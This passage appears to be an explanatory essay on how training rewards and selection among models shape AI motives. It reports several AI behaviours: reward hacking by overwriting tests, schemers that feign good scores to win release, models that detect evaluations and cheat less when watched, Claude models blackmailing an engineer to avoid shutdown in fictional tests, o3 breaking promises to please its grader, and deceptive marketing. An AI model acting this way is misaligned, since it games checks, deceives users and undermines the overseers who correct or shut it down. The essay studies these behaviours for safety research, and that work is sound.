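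In a hypothetical example, a model makes 1,000 attempts at coding tasks. In 990 of them it tries to solve the problem, and half pass the tests. In the other ten it overwrites the tests, which always works. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is 0.505. Training that subtracts this average from each reward gives each pass a weight of 0.495 and each failure −0.505. The ten attempts that overwrite the tests therefore have a total weight of +4.95, and the 990 honest attempts −4.95, so overwriting becomes more common. But if the model had not overwritten the tests in any attempt, training could not have strengthened that behaviour, just as selection cannot spread a variant that no animal carries.

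Reward is only a multiplier in this calculation, and the AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that people overlook this when they assume that a trained model must aim at reward. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that were active just beforehand, which recognised the rubbish and moved the arm. It would strengthen a plan to obtain reward only if the robot already had one that had contributed to the result. Training also strengthens habits that merely accompany success, which is how the coin agents learned to run to the right.

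Others think Turner's claim is too broad. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern, who argued that reward really is the target of many reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest case is a program that predicts the reward for each possible move and picks the move with the highest predicted reward. Turner was writing about methods like the one above, which don't necessarily do this.

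The robot in Turner's example would have to discover the idea of reward for itself, but a language model learns about graders, rewards and misbehaving AI systems from text before its reinforcement learning starts. It may then reason about what a grader will check, and if that reasoning helps, training will strengthen it. Turner has since accepted this point, though he still doubts that ordinary training will produce a model that cares mainly about the reward signal. His original argument shows that we can't deduce a desire for reward from the training method, but some models could still have one.

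### The motives of a coding agent

A motive can affect its own chances of surviving training, much as a gene can affect its own chances of spreading. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) build on this idea in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They treat a model as a collection of computations, each gaining or losing influence depending on the results of the behaviour it causes. They define a motive as a computation that favours actions expected to bring about some result. They use the term to describe behaviour and do not claim that a researcher could find a separate part of the network for each motive.

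Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a grading model. They draw a graph of causes and effects, which in simplified form runs:

agent's actions → tests passed and grader's score → reward → motive's influence after release → long-term consequences

The researchers estimate how strongly training favours a motive by finding the motive's goal on the graph and asking whether pursuing it would also increase the motive's influence after release.

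Suppose, with invented scores, that a task has ten tests, one of which is wrong, and that the grader awards up to five points but takes one off if the agent admits to a problem. An agent that simply wants to do what the user asked writes correct code, fails the faulty test and reports it. It scores 9 + 4 = 13. Three very different agents could all score 15:

| What the agent wants | Reward in training | If developers sincerely offer a high reward for something harmful | After release |
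|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 15 | Accepts | Probably goes on doing whatever seems likely to score well |
| A distant goal that it can pursue only if released | 15 | Probably refuses, to avoid losing its chance | Tries to gain power when this seems safe |
| Many narrow things, such as passing tests and pleasing graders | 15 | Depends on the particular drives | Depends on the drives, but may act much as it did in training |

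Mallen and Shlegeris call an agent with a distant goal of this kind a schemer. Their usual example is an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run. It therefore wants power, so it wants its developers to release it. They call an agent a fitness-seeker if it aims at being selected or at something close to the cause of its selection, such as reward. They call a patchwork of narrow drives a kludge if it happens to produce high-scoring behaviour on the training tasks.

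All three agents would fit the faulty test and hide the problem, so the training reward cannot distinguish between them. The agent that only wants to help the user is at a disadvantage because the scoring is flawed. If the developers corrected the test and stopped penalising honesty, that agent could score as well as the others.

Whether training strengthens a motive can also depend on the agent's abilities. An agent might want a high number in the log file where the developers record rewards. As long as it can raise that number only by passing tests, training strengthens this motive. If it learns to edit the log without changing the reward that the training program uses, it gets what it wants, but training no longer strengthens the motive.

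Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* further divides fitness-seekers by what they want. An agent that wants reward on its current task should accept a sincere offer of reward for bad behaviour, even if its developers will then retrain it, while an agent that wants to remain in use should decline. The two might also differ when developers ask a model to monitor a copy of itself. The reward-seeker has reason to report the copy's misbehaviour, since its reward depends on monitoring well. The other agent might keep quiet, because a report could lead the developers to withdraw both. These are idealised cases, and an agent may not believe that an offer is sincere.

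Mallen and Shlegeris point out in a footnote that their definition of a motive can fit any behaviour, since an observer can always describe an agent as wanting to do exactly what it did in each situation. They consider this helpful because it lets them describe goals and fixed habits in the same terms. But it also means that the definition can't be used by itself to predict behaviour, so the graph is useful only when combined with some view about which motives a model is likely to have.

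### Tendencies that come before the reward

Mallen and Shlegeris compare the problem to updating a probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before reinforcement learning a model is 20 times as likely to be motivated by following instructions as by reward. If training then favours the reward motive by a factor of five, following instructions is still four times as likely. An observer who looked only at which motive scored best would wrongly predict the reward motive.

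Pretraining is the most obvious source of these earlier tendencies. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models never try some of the hacks that reinforcement learning would have rewarded, so they don't adopt them, and their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from text. Pretraining's influence should weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning.

Other considerations favour different motives. One general motive might need fewer of the network's parameters than a separate drive for every task, which favours reward-seeking and scheming over a patchwork of drives. Counting the possibilities also favours scheming, because an enormous number of distant goals would each give an agent a reason to seek release. But an agent that wants paperclips does unnecessary work if it reasons on every task that a high test score will help it get them, and training may favour agents that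 want the reward directly or rely on quick habits. Mallen and Shlegeris put no figures on these tendencies, so they cannot say which will prevail.

The variety of the training tasks matters too. When an agent with only narrow drives meets a new kind of task, none of those drives may fit, and training will strengthen any more general motive that produces a good score. But if developers use only a handful of scoring methods, one narrow drive for each could be enough.

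Developers also test a model before releasing it and change its training if they dislike the results, which adds a second kind of selection. A sincere offer of reward for bad behaviour could expose a reward-seeker, and the developers would then try to train the motive out. If they kept adjusting the training until nothing looked wrong, the result might be a model with good motives or one that had learned to recognise tests.

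Mallen wrote in 2026 that the original account should have said more about what it leaves out. A capable model might reflect on its own motives and revise them, and this could matter more than the reward. Models that share notes or a long-term memory could also pass on ideas that spread for reasons unrelated to training, much as people acquire many of their motives from their culture. The account also assumes that the order of events matters little, but if developers catch a model using one hack early, it may never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward. And if advanced AI systems one day design their successors in detail, knowing what scored well may be of little use for predicting how those successors behave.

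### When the rewarded behaviour stays the same

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models rewarded for the same behaviour can turn out differently, which implies that reward alone does not determine what a model learns. Models that learned to hack rewards in coding tasks also became more likely to misbehave in unrelated situations. When the training instructions presented the hacking as acceptable, it still earned reward, but the misbehaviour spread less.

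Mallen and Shlegeris suggest why this technique, called inoculation prompting, might work. If the instructions forbid a hack, rewarding it strengthens disobedience. If they permit it, an agent that follows instructions can also earn full reward, so training no longer works against that motive. The effect of rewarding the same edit to a test file therefore depends on what the model believes it has been asked to do.

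The protection may be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide such misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. Anthropic researchers have also produced a model that hacked rewards when coding but behaved well in conversation. It seems to have had different drives in different settings, and a developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed the problem.

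Earlier training can also change what a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents about how they were supposed to behave, and then on examples of good conduct. Models trained on the same examples could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had seen beforehand.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes used blackmail in fictional dilemmas, for instance to stop an engineer from shutting them down. The team concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, rather than training that had accidentally rewarded similar behaviour. In unfamiliar situations where the models could use tools and act on their own, they seemed to fall back on what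 they had learned in pretraining, perhaps including stories about dangerous AI. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI character had a name other than Claude.

The team then compared several ways of correcting the problem. They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and did not give in. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. For another set of examples, they prompted the AI to think about its values, again kept only the cases in which it resisted, and removed the prompt before training. Training on this set reduced the rate to about 3%.

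Both sets had passed the same filter, which tested only whether the AI had given in. Someone who knew the filter but had not read the examples would have had no reason to expect one set to work so much better. The difference seems to come from the explanations, since the better examples more often discussed why the action would be wrong. The results were similar when the sets were cut to the same number of examples.

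Examples less similar to the tests also worked well. In these, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. Three million tokens of these examples (a token is a word or part of a word) improved results on the blackmail-style tests about as much as 85 million tokens of the closely matched ones, and also improved results on a broader check for misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered. When the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's written principles more closely, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

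In a separate experiment, documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The reduction lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks designed to make the model harmless.

Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate examples, without reward, so they cannot show how strongly reward affects behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in tasks that encourage it. Their results are good evidence for the narrower point that a rule for choosing which behaviour to strengthen can omit something that greatly affects what the model does elsewhere.

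### Do models think about their graders?

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) looks for signs of reward-seeking in o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It follows o3 through a period of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. On tests of the model's conduct, the share of cases in which o3 remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on such tests. The model also searched its files for a grader more often and reasoned more about how its work would be scored or monitored, even in a test where the length of its reasoning hardly changed.

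This is what we would expect if thinking about graders helped the model score well, but we cannot tell from it how the model will behave. In one test, the model had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had already submitted privately. By the end of training, it reasoned about oversight and reward far more often but misbehaved about as often as before. The model's written reasoning can also be hard to interpret. In some cases, the model seemed to treat "training" and "evaluation" as the same thing.

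A better test would change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes such a test. Telling the model what the grader wants might not work, because a capable model may suspect a trick, so the team trained copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another learned the reverse.

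Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. A model loyal to the leadership should break the promise more often when it believes that the *leadership* wants the task finished. A model that follows the grader should do the opposite. The team tried this on an early and a late version of o3, both from before safety training:

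| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the two beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify records, showed a similar pattern.

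The team also tested the model on harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They compared four stages of o3's training on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the model sided with the grader more often as training went on, whether the rival authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Its preferences changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader. The trend towards the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

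They checked their method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It usually identified which of the three a model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers then tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tests. The hacking version of gpt-oss-120b followed the grader's preferred style much more closely than the original did, with the average effect of the grader's preference rising from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, the effect rose only from 2 to 15.

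These are the most direct results so far on whether reinforcement learning makes a model care about its grader, and they suggest that it can. Turner's argument is no reason to dismiss them, because it was about what must happen, not what might. But the results do not show that o3 wanted reward for its own sake, because a schemer that expected a good score to help it get released would also follow the grader. The evidence on o3 comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the copies in ways the team did not intend.

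It is also unclear how much of this tendency remains in a released model. In the falsified-records test, OpenAI found that reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% of cases late in reinforcement learning to 2.7% in the released o3, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. In an impossible coding task, reasoning about grading and oversight fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. A commenter on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* noticed that the released o3 scored lower in that environment than two versions from earlier in training, and suspected that safety training had caused the drop.

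### Comparing models from different companies

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

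The two models also differ in their pretraining, their safety training and the tasks they practised. Any of these could affect the result, so the comparison doesn't establish that Google rewarded cheating and OpenAI did not. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in only 8.0% of runs. To isolate the effect of reward, researchers would have to train copies of the same model, changing only the reward. Redwood's hacking models come closer to this, because Højmark and colleagues could compare each one with the model it started from.

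A low score may also mean that a model recognised the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation where it often cheated, then added a line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the findings very tentative, but they are a reason for caution about the tracker. InternetUA reports that Gray Swan gave Fable 5.2 and another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, the same cheating rate of 4.1%, but on peralice's tests Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often.

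Instructions can change how often a model cheats without changing its training. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and checked all 1,518 attempts. Strict warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned, and cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the computers that ran the test. Nobody could have worked out either figure from the training rewards alone, because each model's past rewards were the same under every prompt.

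*最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that five models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of attempts in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute attributes cheating largely to the training techniques used, including safety training, and not just to how capable a model is. That is plausible, but training techniques include much more than the reward.

### Predictions a developer could make

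A developer who knows the scoring rule can still predict a good deal. If one test in ten is wrong and the model sometimes writes code to pass the faulty tests, further training should make it do so more often. Correcting those tests should remove the advantage of writing such code. If the grader cannot tell a finished job from a convincing report of one, the developer should expect some convincing reports that unfinished work is done. These predictions apply to tasks like those in training, and they are most reliable when the model has already tried the behaviour and the scoring clearly favours it.

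A developer has much less evidence for predicting whether a model that tailors its work to faulty tests will also lie to a customer, or whether it will behave well when it believes nobody is watching. In OpenAI's test, for example, the released o3 seldom falsified records, but the researchers could not tell whether it had learned to behave well for good reasons.

The developer has to study the model itself to answer such questions. They can compare versions from different stages of training, or change a single belief or instruction while keeping the task the same. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 broke a promise 87% of the time or 9% of the time, depending on what it believed about its grader. Both rates were compatible with the rule that a finished task earns reward, so the researchers could tell which to expect only after they had changed that belief.

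## Does competition between AI models make them behave like evolved organisms?

Selection continues after a model's training ends. Companies release some versions and discard others, customers choose among the released ones, and developers reuse the code, data and outputs of those that do well. Some writers conclude that this process is literally natural selection. If they are right, what biologists know about evolved organisms should help us predict how future models will behave.

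### From competition to selfishness

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI development meets the standard conditions for natural selection. Companies, armies and private users need different things, so their AI agents will vary. Developers adapt earlier agents or imitate a rival's, so new agents will resemble old ones. And people will copy some agents more than others.

Real models already show inheritance and variation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among 2 million models on Hugging Face, where developers publish models and adapt one another's. An adapted model often keeps its parent's licence, language and task, but developers sometimes change one of these. Inheritance of these traits doesn't show that models develop selfish motives, so Hendrycks's argument needs further steps.

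He expects competition to supply them. A company that lets AI agents act without waiting for human approval will work faster than its rivals, which will then have to do the same. Some users will also loosen their agents' rules. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so it will sometimes earn less. Agents that only seem useful, or that a business can't easily switch off, will also stay in use longer. Since people copy the agents that do well, all these traits become more common. Eventually AI agents design their own successors, and people lose what influence they had.

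Animals often cooperate, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual causes of cooperation would protect people from AI models. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours help that lowers the helper's own fitness only when it goes to relatives, and AI models are not related to us. Animals also help others that help them in return, but a much more capable AI might gain little from what we could offer. Both mechanisms might work well between AI models, which could then cooperate with each other but not with people.

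Hendrycks uses "selfish" in an unusually broad sense, for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. An AI system that does a job well enough to replace a worker therefore counts as selfish. Competition plausibly favours selfishness in this sense, but it doesn't follow that the systems will seek power or resist shutdown.

### Darwinian spaces

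In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI models may meet the minimal conditions for selection, but deny that we can infer from this which traits will spread. They rely on Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", in which each dimension measures one feature of an evolving population. Some populations are clear cases of Darwinian evolution and others are marginal.

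Evolution by selection depends partly on how accurately individuals copy themselves. If copying is too inaccurate, the descendants of a successful variant lose whatever made it successful. If copying is perfect, no new variants appear, which is why most computer viruses are a marginal case of evolution by selection. A population can also improve step by step when small changes in traits have small effects on success, but it gets stuck if almost every small change is disastrous. It also matters how far success depends on an individual's own traits instead of luck.

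Boudry and Friederich argue that AI models differ from clear cases of selection. Developers can borrow ideas from a rival's model as well as from its predecessor, which mixes the lines of descent. (Bacteria also acquire genes from unrelated bacteria, so this alone doesn't prevent selection.) Developers can also replace a whole design at once rather than altering it slightly. Most importantly, people with some foresight decide which changes to make and which models to keep. The Hugging Face family trees are consistent with this, because the typical changes in a trait nearly all run in a consistent direction, as we would expect if developers make them for a reason.

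### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI models to domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control. Dogs, like wolves, vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they leave, so they meet the minimal conditions for selection. But people killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked them, and many breeds became docile. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using the minimal definition to show that AI models undergo selection, then drawing conclusions that hold only when nobody directs that selection.

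Domesticated does not mean safe, as breeders of fighting dogs have shown. An army could likewise select AI systems for how well they kill.

Hendrycks had anticipated the distinction between natural and artificial selection. He argued that developers under competitive pressure have little real choice, so they select whatever keeps them competitive. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also favour safety. Passengers avoid dangerous airlines. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for customers, although regulation helped.

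This is a good answer to anyone who infers selfishness from competition alone. But airline passengers are themselves harmed by crashes, and crashes are hard to hide. By contrast, a company that buys an AI model to write advertisements may profit when the model misleads the public. Its purchases then favour deceptive models, even though people control all the copying.

Boudry and Friederich also consider the objection that a capable model might work out what developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. They reply that the objection assumes the model is already selfish. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, the trait would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

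Charles Ofria's digital organisms are evidence against the first part of this reply, because they had no wish to survive but still evolved to behave differently during his tests. The case is more consistent with the second part, since Ofria noticed this behaviour and eventually found a way to stop it.

### When tests choose the next generation

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates what happens when developers repeatedly choose models by their test results. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", each with two numbers, a signal for how good it looks in a test and a value for how much good it really does. A deceptive belief has a positive signal and a negative value.

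Each test question draws on some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score *F* depends on their average signal. A model's chance of becoming a parent of the next generation is proportional to

*e*^(*βF*)

where *β* sets how much test results matter. If one model scores 0.5 and another 0.4, the first is 1.1 times as likely to be chosen when *β* is 1, and about 4.5 times as likely when *β* is 15. Value has no direct effect on selection, so a model that does harm loses no customers unless the test detects the harm.

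The results depend mainly on *ρ*, the correlation between signal and value. In the simplest version, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

1/4 − arcsin(*ρ*)/(2π)

which is 25% when the test reveals nothing about value (*ρ* = 0), 10% when *ρ* is 0.8, and zero when the correlation is perfect. At *ρ* = 0, selection raised the share to an average of 35% over 50 runs. It removed beliefs that looked bad and kept those that looked good, half of which could be expected to do harm. Raising *β* made this happen faster but hardly changed the outcome.

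Eicher then drew the beliefs from three clusters. Benign and deceptive beliefs had the same average signal, and neutral beliefs had a lower one. Suppose a population has 45 benign beliefs, 45 neutral and 10 deceptive. If selection removes all the neutral ones, the deceptive share rises from 10% to 18%, even though selection never favours a deceptive belief over a benign one. Eicher reports a larger rise, from 10% to 32%, but the 10% is the size of the deceptive cluster, while the 32% counts every harmful belief with a positive signal, including any from the other clusters.

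In another version, new models sometimes replaced one of their beliefs with another from the wider pool. With *β* at 15, this raised the average final score from 0.70 to 0.96. Stronger selection was also associated with slightly lower true value.

Eicher tried several remedies:

| Change to the simulation | Test score | True value | Deceptive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests gradually become better at detecting value | Falls | Probably rises | Falls by 4.4 points |
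| New questions target common deceptive beliefs | No clear change | Falls | No clear fall |
| Both, with mutation | No clear change | Rises | Falls by 8.7 points |

The combination worked best, but Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three parts are necessary.

These figures don't measure how deceptive real models are, because Eicher chose the starting proportions. But the simulation does show a weakness in the comparison with dogs, whose owners could select for docility because they could see which dogs bit people. In the simulation, harmful traits spread even though evaluators controlled every choice of parent and no model began with a plan to deceive them.

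### Models that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI programs that design their own descendants while people decide how much computing power each line receives. That allocation is a program's fitness. Average fitness need not rise, because a successful program may design poor successors. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, A's line has 3 members and B's has 1,024.

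Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable level under two extra assumptions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a copy that will only ever copy itself. If real ability and fooling human evaluators add separately to a program's fitness, and its descendants inherit the two independently, selection maximises both. Harris suggests allocating computing power by automated tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the advantage of fooling people but would not prevent reward hacking.

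The result about deception depends on the assumption that deception pays. Suppose that a deceptive program leaves 20% more successors than an honest one if nobody catches it, and none if somebody does. If evaluators catch it with probability *q* in each generation, it leaves on average

1.2 × (1 − *q*)

successors for every one that an honest program leaves. Deception then spreads only if *q* is below one sixth. Hendrycks and his critics could therefore agree about how selection works and still make opposite predictions, because they expect different rates of detection.

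### Agents competing for customers

Experiments with language models suggest that deception can help them compete for human approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On simulated social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. These increases occurred even when the models were told to stay truthful. Each percentage is relative to the behaviour's starting level, so a large increase can still leave a behaviour rare.

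In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. The client, also a language model, could not check the bidders' claims about themselves. After a round of bidding, each agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. In the version of the experiment that allowed deception, Qwen3-Max raised its win rate from 12% to 56% and made more false claims. Deceptive strategies also worked better in new scenarios than honest ones.

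Ying and colleagues' experiment can't establish their claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy. Each agent revised its instructions only once, and no population of honest and deceptive agents competed over generations. Most agents were also deceptive before any revision. In single-round bidding without permission to deceive, every model made at least one false claim in at least 84% of its bids. More deception didn't reliably help agents win, either. Permission to deceive raised the share of GPT-5's statements that were deceptive from 64% to 78%, but its win rate only from 6% to 8%. Each contest ended when the client chose a winner, so bidders never had to deliver what they had promised.

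Both studies changed how individual models behaved, so they are closer to selection inside a training run than to selection among models. They are evidence that deception can win customers, which Hendrycks's argument depends on. Whether deception would spread depends on whether developers build their next models from the ones that win customers.

### Who controls the copying

When buyers decide which models succeed, selection should favour models that are cheap, capable, pleasant to use and difficult to replace, even if the models don't care about their own survival. It should also favour honesty where buyers can check the results, as they can with a program that has to run, but less so where they can't or where dishonesty harms someone else.

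When developers decide which models to keep, selection favours whatever passes their tests. They can select for honesty and willingness to shut down, as breeders selected for docility, but they will also keep any harmful trait that their tests miss.

We can predict self-preservation much more confidently when models control their own copying. If they could copy themselves without supervision and had to compete for computing power, those that let people delete them would leave fewer copies. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and agree with Hendrycks that it could be extremely dangerous. They doubt that highly intelligent systems would leave their evolution to blind selection, since they could plan it. But selection can continue even when systems plan their evolution. In Harris's model, programs design their successors, and the lines that receive the most computing power can still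 take over. To prevent this, the systems would also have to agree on which lines to copy.

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment does the selecting. According to Stuff, they accept that breeder-like control makes a catastrophe less likely, but warn that a system could still escape. Their main recommendation, according to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that the reproduction of AI systems should stay under complete and centralised human control.

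The speed of change also depends on who controls copying. With the brown mice's 10% advantage, a trait takes 49 generations to spread from 1% of a population to a majority. If each generation of models lasts six months, that is about 24 years, which gives developers many chances to notice the trait and select against it. Developers could also spread the trait much faster by copying it from a rival. If models replaced themselves every day without supervision, 49 generations would take seven weeks.
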